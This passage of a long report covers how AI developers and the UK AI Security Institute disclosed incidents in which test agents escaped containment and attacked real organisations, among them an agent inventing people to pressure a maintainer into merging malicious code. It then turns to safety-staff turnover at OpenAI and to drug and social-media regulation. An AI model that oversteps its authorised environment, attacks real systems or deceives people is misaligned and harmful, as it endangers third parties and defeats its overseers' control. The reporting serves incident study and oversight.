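This is a serious argument, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when to pause, how much and for how long. Its summer pauses covered tests and some training, and outsiders had no published threshold for judging the restart. The old pledge had weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in a safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed itself. The gap began in May 2025, while the pledge was still in force. Anthropic weakened its written standard in February but acted more strictly in August than that standard required, so the policy alone is a poor guide to what the company tolerates.

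### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular, which had again left internet access open. Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, after learning of OpenAI's attack, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson told the Hindustan Times that it had also notified the authorities. Google told the public only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the breaches.

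Google's reason was that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped in all three cases. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, it did not class the behaviour as misalignment, though it did work with Irregular on changes to the tests. People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments similarly tended to treat a near miss as a success. Anthropic's later work gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. One of its models also stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually went on attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. If Gemini stopped only half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of it stopping in all three cases.

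Other organizations count near misses differently. In May, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) called this a near miss and spent more on security.

Meta also disclosed a breach linked to Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* places Meta's disclosure after OpenAI's. Neither report dates the breach, so the table omits Meta.

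| Organization | Agents acted | Organization learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

### The UK institute's tests

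The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the most warning of any organisation in the table. Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it was running agents with live internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says both choices were deliberate, to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

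AISI's general security monitoring detected odd traffic on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The rule stayed the same but permitted more danger with each more capable model. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

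Four days is little time to redesign a test, and OpenAI had described an escape from a sealed environment, which AISI's agents did not need to attempt. But Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and the next day AISI's agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, began acting against real targets. Neither Anthropic's July post nor AISI's summary mentions either one warning the other. Anthropic was still confirming its findings, but a brief notice to everyone testing Mythos 5 without filters might have prevented most of the 19 actions.

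### Whether companies learned to look or the failure kept happening

The dates suggest that the disclosures clustered because people had started looking for breaches. Google's breaches and at least two of Anthropic's four took place between January and May, but they came to light only after OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic and Irregular to review old tests. Irregular said the same problem had affected Google and the other companies, so their cases are closer to a single mistake by one contractor than to independent failures.

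There is also good evidence that the failure kept happening. The open connection had gone unnoticed since at least January, and in that time models from different developers used it to attack real companies. AISI's runs are stronger evidence because they took place after OpenAI's disclosure, were unrelated to Irregular's mistake and involved models from two developers. The attack may have surprised people inside OpenAI less than those outside. A congressional letter published by Capitol Releases quotes an employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

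The number of disclosures is weak evidence of how often agents do this. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, and it gave every agent internet access. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Establishing one would require searching every developer's transcripts in the same way and dating each incident by when it happened.

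### METR's proposal and its count of 44 incidents

On 28 July METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, an investigation should first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause.

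The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain a model to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests doing narrower inquiries first to give the public basic facts sooner.

One reason for going to such trouble is that a harmful act does not prove a harmful motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* observes that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's inquiry began with a benign explanation and ended with a worrying one. The first explanation was unreliable in both cases, and a developer that fixes only the cause it first identifies may fix the wrong thing. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios, in *AI's agent containment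 problem is getting harder*, that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if agents keep the same motives and become more capable every six months.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the proposal than the six days METR had at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on the incidents by late November.

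METR had been collecting such cases before the summer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and only two from companies in confidence. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the public cases, and an OpenAI post supplied the other three. The counts therefore depend on which companies publish, so Anthropic's large share is not evidence that its models behave worse.

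METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also discloses that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR says it needs good relations with the companies it assesses.

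### How incidents reach other developers

Public databases rely mostly on published reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. The monitor has one entry for Anthropic's breaches (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*) and another that covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's (*AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*), so anyone counting entries would count Anthropic's twice. The AI Incident Database avoids some double counting by grouping reports of the same event. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches open sources for signs that AI systems are covertly pursuing goals of their own. None of these methods could have found Google's breaches while Google and Irregular kept them private.

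Developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it can pass on only what its members have noticed. Its director testified to a House subcommittee about AI agents and cybersecurity on 4 June (Meserole, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). By then Claude and Gemini had broken into real organizations, and neither developer knew. When the news spread, Anthropic got it from OpenAI's public post and Google from a contractor they shared.

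Some American states now require developers to report certain serious incidents. A duty that applies only above a threshold of harm would miss breaches like Google's, which Google says harmed nobody, and developers cannot report breaches they have not found. Requests without legal force can go unanswered. In his letter, Casar asked how often Anthropic's internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, and he says the company did not answer. Fortune (2026) argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's comparison with an aircraft manufacturer that limited the scope of a crash investigation.

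Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about breaches. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development, and Casar pressed Anthropic for its logs. Nobody could make such demands of Google while its breaches were unknown. Companies also want to keep their training methods from competitors.

Compulsory disclosure could make this worse. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's concern that developers might avoid looking for risks they would then have to reveal. METR suggests letting developers report some matters only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. NASA serves as this kind of intermediary for pilots. But pilots usually know when something has gone wrong, while Anthropic had to search its transcripts to find out that it had anything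 to report.

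## Safety staff who left and the knowledge that went with them

Transcripts show a developer what an agent did, but not why staff let a test continue or which repairs had already failed. Employees hold much of that knowledge, and safety staff at AI companies change jobs often. Organizations lose what they have learned as people leave, routines change or skills go unused, a process called organizational forgetting. If an institution forgets the lesson of one failure before the next, it can go through many failures in a gradual takeoff and still learn little from them.

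### How fast organizations forget

The best-known estimate comes from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The yards needed far fewer hours per ship as they gained experience. Economists usually measured that experience by counting every ship a yard had ever built, which assumes that a yard forgets nothing. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). In their model, a yard's knowledge shrinks a little each month and grows with each new ship:

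*Kₜ* = *λKₜ₋₁* + *qₜ*

Here *Kₜ* is the yard's knowledge in month *t*, *qₜ* is the number of ships it built that month, and *λ* is the share of the previous month's knowledge that the yard retained. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut cites César Hidalgo for the three researchers' conclusion that yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month.

Suppose a shipyard has the knowledge gained from building 100 ships, then stops work and retains 85 percent of its knowledge each month. It has 85 ships' worth after one month, 72 after two, and about 14 after a year (100 × 0.85¹²). If it retains only 75 percent a month, it has about three after a year.

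Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives and controlled for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting and thought the true rate might be zero. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave the yard in the example with between 48 and 69 ships' worth of knowledge after a year. The estimates in this dispute therefore range from almost total loss to possibly none.

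Ten years earlier, Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had questioned how much the yards learned in the first place. At Calship, one of the largest, output per worker rose as the yard acquired more equipment and as the quality of its ships fell, so part of what looked like learning was a lower standard. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

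The shipyards are also weak evidence about departures. Argote, Beckman and Epple checked whether hiring and firing explained the loss of knowledge and found no significant effect. One possible reason is that the yards were building a standard ship, so much of the knowledge was built into their tools, layouts and division of labor. A small team working on an unsolved problem probably keeps more of its knowledge in people's heads, but no one can estimate from the shipyard figures how much an AI company loses when such a team breaks up.

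### The safety teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling systems smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models. OpenAI later added others, and has since dissolved or reorganised nearly all of them.

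| Team | Formed | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Dissolved May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Dissolved October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Dissolved early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | 2023 | Moved under a joint head of research and safety, July 2026 | Continues under a new head |
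| Preparedness | 2023 | Reportedly dissolved July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leads for each type of risk |

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply across its research. Leike blamed OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for advanced AI, broke up when Miles Brundage left to work independently.

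OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong on the list. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI describing the job as keeping AI systems safe and aligned with human values. If Platformer is right, there was little technical knowledge to lose. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

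The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and called the change streamlining. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, so the dispute is partly about whether "disbanded" is the right word for it. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, now works on self-improving AI.

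The change is defensible. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as The Next Web points out, and specialists who sit with the engineers may be heard sooner. Uber drew the opposite lesson from the crash in Tempe and created a safety department separate from its developers. The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. OpenAI did well by that test in September, when it announced that it had stopped training its most capable models.

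OpenAI's safety leadership has also changed. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left in July 2026. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, had left in November 2024. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Heidecke's work had covered alignment, reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, and that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Fortune (2026). But the heads of enterprise sales, applications and the Sora video app also left in 2026, so rapid turnover at OpenAI is not limited to safety.

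### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

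OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. The leaders also said OpenAI does not fire anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

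The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. In Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the company to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the access itself was not a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given.

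OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fired the researchers for breaking a reasonable rule or because their campaigning annoyed it. Understanding AI observes that a company that had retaliated against critics would have good reason to deny it, and OpenAI's remaining staff know this. They may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders.

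Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, and the three fired researchers made the same complaint in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI could lose the benefit of what its staff know even while they still work there.

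Under the agreement Mowshowitz describes, Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee's memory of a meeting with no minutes may therefore never reach the public, even if the employee is willing to talk.

### Whether OpenAI forgot anything

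Somebody else may take over the work when an employee leaves, so a departure alone does not show that an organization has forgotten something. Better evidence would be an incident that repeated a mistake the organization had already documented, after the people who understood it had left. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia comes close because it followed years of workforce cuts at NASA, but budgets and schedules also played a part.

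Nobody has documented a case at OpenAI in which a lesson was lost because safety staff left. Staff missed the warnings of May and June 2026 before Heidecke left and before the company reorganised Preparedness, so neither change can explain why they missed them. The Superalignment team might have reacted differently if OpenAI had kept it, but that is a guess. OpenAI did have to relearn one documented lesson, about giving agents impossible tasks. The more likely explanation is that the company never applied its 2025 fix to its research models, and there is no public evidence that the people who made the fix had left.

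The dispute about Astra suggests that forgetting may not be the problem. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued that developers should preserve their ability to read models' written reasoning. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI has since changed its models' design so that they can think longer before writing each piece of that reasoning, which may make the reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report on the subject "confused", though he too warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

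If the change does make models harder to monitor, OpenAI made it while employing two people who had led the case against doing so. Balesni was circulating a proposal against such designs inside the company in August and discussed it with a board member. OpenAI already knew the lesson, but the researchers lacked the authority to make the company follow it, and more stable staffing would not have given them that authority.

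An institution can also forget a promise when nobody is responsible for keeping it. The nearest thing to a documented case is OpenAI's pledge in 2023 to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share. The shortfall began before OpenAI dissolved the team, so the dissolution did not cause it, but it did remove the group with the strongest reason to demand the rest.

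OpenAI could settle some of this by naming the person responsible for each commitment in its Preparedness Framework and saying who takes over when that person leaves. In August it named Jain as the executive the risk leaders report to, but only after the press reported that the team was gone.

### What departing staff take with them and leave behind

Staff who leave one developer often join another organization that can use what they know. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and then to Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng also joined. Scandinaro came to OpenAI from Anthropic, and METR has since hired Greenblatt. These moves may benefit the field as a whole. Anthropic learned of its own breaches because OpenAI published an account of its attack, and staff who change employers can share lessons that no company would publish.

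The shipyards offer some support for this too. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that yards that started later were more productive at first than the early yards had been, apparently because they had learned from them. But once a yard was running, it did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning. If AI companies are similar, experienced recruits will help a new developer more than an established one. Confidentiality also limits what recruits can share. Even in its unusually open agreement with METR, Anthropic tells employees not to share the designs of its models, which may be needed to fully explain why a model misbehaved.

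Written rules and reports can outlast the people who wrote them. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, just after the official in charge had stepped down, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In August 2026, after the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI still used the framework's critical threshold to slow the release of Astra. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack remains public, although OpenAI has fired its main contact for the report. But documents still need someone with the time and standing to apply them. NASA had the Rogers Commission's findings on the Challenger accident for 17 years before it lost Columbia.

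### The American and British institutes

Governments can lose expertise in the same way. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and write guidance for developers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Axios reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, a serious threat to such a new institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on voluntary standards, demonstrable national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessments of foreign models.

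The centre clearly kept some of its ability to test models after its name and mission changed. In September 2025 it published a technical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI credited it with finding security flaws in ChatGPT's agent. Finding out how much knowledge was lost would require counting the original testers who remained and checking whether the centre could still run its 2024 tests. The narrower mission may matter more, because an institute can keep the same experts but stop asking them about a risk.

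Britain also renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security" and dropping bias and freedom of speech from its work. But it kept testing the leading developers' models throughout, and is probably the best example of continuity in government. This continuity did not prevent its agents from taking unauthorised actions in July 2026. The institute still remembered its earlier judgment about internet access, but it would have been safer to question that judgment.

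## Drug disasters and social media harms: which failures change the law

Neither the American nor the British institute can make developers fix the problems its testers find. That usually takes a law, and legislatures respond to some failures within months and to others hardly at all. The United States rewrote its drug laws in 1938 and 1962, each time soon after a disaster. Doctors and parents have worried about social media since at least 2011, but most of the binding rules are only a few years old.

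### Problems, policies and openings

The political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential explanation of such differences in 1984. He drew on an earlier theory that organizations look for answers to the problems they meet but also contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Kingdon described three separate streams in government. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds specialists' proposals, and the politics stream includes the parties in power, interest groups and the national mood. A law becomes likely when all three meet during a window of opportunity.

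Most opportunities to change policy pass without being used. The steps in policymaking can come in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain. A solution may have to exist before anyone important cares about the problem, because attention often moves elsewhere before officials can design one.

Kingdon thought problems often need a push from a crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event. In 1997, Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely as an event that is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have any effect.

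After most disasters, press coverage and official concern rise and then fade without lasting change. School shootings in America, for example, regularly capture attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival campaigners fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the opportunity for policy change tends to come as experience of similar events accumulates, rather than from a single event.

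A new law does not prove that a government has learned, either. Congress passed 11 laws in response to Covid-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws funded relief, testing and care and were not aimed at preventing another pandemic. Policy scholars distinguish instrumental learning, which adjusts the tools of a policy, from social learning, which changes how people understand the problem and its causes. This is close to Argyris's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning.

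Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns. Governments may change policy at once without studying the event, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks. They may hold an inquiry that states the obvious or protects officials. They may change policy in ways that have little to do with what the inquiry recommended. They may investigate carefully and then do nothing. In the fifth pattern, they investigate carefully and act on the findings, and his example is the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He regards only this last pattern as real policy learning, and thinks it is uncommon.

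### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In June 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as a tablet or powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. No law required a toxicity test. The company sent 633 shipments around the country, and patients, many of them children with sore throats, died of kidney failure. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* puts the deaths at 107, though *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* counts 105.

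The American Medical Association received the first reports of deaths on 11 October. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the legal power to seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the label was false.

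Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933 to replace the weak drug law of 1906, but it was still stuck in Congress when the deaths occurred. According to the FDA, public outcry over the deaths pushed the bill through and reshaped its provisions on drugs. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, whereas previously the government had to pursue dangerous drugs after people had bought them. In Argyris's terms this was double-loop learning, because it changed who had to prove what and when.

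Other drugs from the same period offer something close to a controlled comparison. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained in 1937 that the new drug dinitrophenol had caused many deaths and cases of blindness over several years and was still causing them. He also listed fatal liver damage from cinchophen, a drug that people took for painful conditions. These deaths occurred under the same weak law, while the same bill was before Congress, but they had not got it passed. Campbell gave no totals, so the elixir may have killed more people than either drug. The elixir killed its victims faster, within two months, and an ordinary laboratory could show why it was deadly.

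### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative first sold in West Germany, and doctors began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. On 15 November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told its manufacturer that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations in newborns. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects attributed to it, according to Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

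Few of thalidomide's victims were American. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe. In early August 1962 the government announced that investigators had found no abnormalities among the children of American patients. Later that month the FDA knew of three abnormal births, and doubted that thalidomide had caused one of the three. The FDA's final count was 17, about half from pills obtained overseas, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. That count was probably too low, since a writer who traced American survivors found about 100 still alive. But Congress did not have her figure in 1962, and even 100 would have been a tiny share of the victims.

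Congress did have a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, at first about prices and patents, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. His proposals lacked support in the Senate, and he later said the bill was losing momentum by July 1962, when he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market" (as quoted in Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*). President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, 87 days later.

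Thalidomide was a near miss for most Americans. An official had used the existing law to keep the drug off the market, which could have reassured the public, but press coverage showed how weak the protection was. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. More than a third of the doctors the FDA first interviewed had not followed up with those patients. Photographs of injured European children also made it hard to feel reassured.

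The 1962 amendments closed several of these gaps. Companies had to give the FDA their plans for human trials, and could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had failed to object in time. The law also required proof that a drug worked, which addressed a different weakness in regulation, since thalidomide's effectiveness as a sedative had not been in doubt. *Orphans in the Market* explains that Kefauver lost most of what he had originally wanted on prices. A disaster can therefore get a pending bill passed without determining which of its provisions survive.

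Some critics think Congress chose badly. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. That fall would be a serious loss if many of the missing drugs were good ones. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 critique, calls the amendments "knee-jerk legislation" that entrenched unreliable animal tests. It argues that pregnant rats and mice given thalidomide do not have deformed young, so the tests companies commonly run could have missed the harm that prompted the law.

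### Social media from 2011 to 2026

No single event changed the law on social media the way the elixir changed the law on drugs. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones and social media were behind a sharp decline in teenagers' mental health. That November Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. A coroner concluded in September 2022 that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

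In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Facebook, now Meta, that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, though this figure came from a survey and covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents showed that Facebook was studying a danger it had said little about in public, but they did not prove that Instagram caused depression.

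Haugen testified to the Senate that October, and in February 2022 two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design did not harm minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, partly because its leaders feared the bill would restrict free speech. The senators reintroduced it in 2025. Starting in 2022, several states passed their own laws, and judges blocked some of them on free speech grounds.

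Britain moved sooner. The government set out its plans in 2019 and published a draft bill in May 2021, four months before the Facebook documents appeared. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and since July 2025 it has required platforms to protect children from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Australia took a blunter approach by setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, and the public had roughly a day to comment. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep younger children off or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law's quick passage resembles Birkland's first pattern, in which a government acts without much study. More than 140 researchers and advocates had warned that an age limit was too simple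 a tool. Australia also shows that a government can act quickly without a sudden disaster when it has enough political support, which in this case came from newspapers, parents and both main parties.

In the United States, juries acted on social media harms before Congress did. On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law and failing to protect children from sexual predators. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

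The Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and Google had both said they would appeal. The award is trivial for either company, but Kaley's case was the first of more than 1,500 similar ones to reach trial. If each ended with the same award, the total would be about $9 billion. That would give the companies a strong incentive to change their products, but it would not create a legal requirement for what those products must do.

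The table gives the time from early evidence of harm to a binding rule.

| Harm | Early evidence | Binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Reports of deaths, October 1937 | Drug law signed, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, United States | Lenz's warning, November 1961 | Amendments in effect, February 1963 | 15 months |
| Social media, Britain | Paediatricians' warning, March 2011 | Duties to protect children, July 2025 | 14 years 4 months |
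| Social media, Australia | The same warning | Minimum age in effect, December 2025 | 14 years 8 months |
| Social media, United States | The same warning | No federal law on harmful design by March 2026 | 15 years so far |

These lags depend a lot on the starting point. If we count from the Facebook documents of 2021 instead, the British lag falls to under four years and the Australian one to just over four. The drug laws also took longer than they appear to have, because reformers had spent more than four years on the first bill before anyone took the elixir, and Kefauver's inquiry had begun two years before Lenz gave his warning. The disasters sped up only the last stage of each reform. Even so, American social media reformers have had a bill since 2022, and no event has been sudden enough to get it passed.

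### Why social media rules took so long

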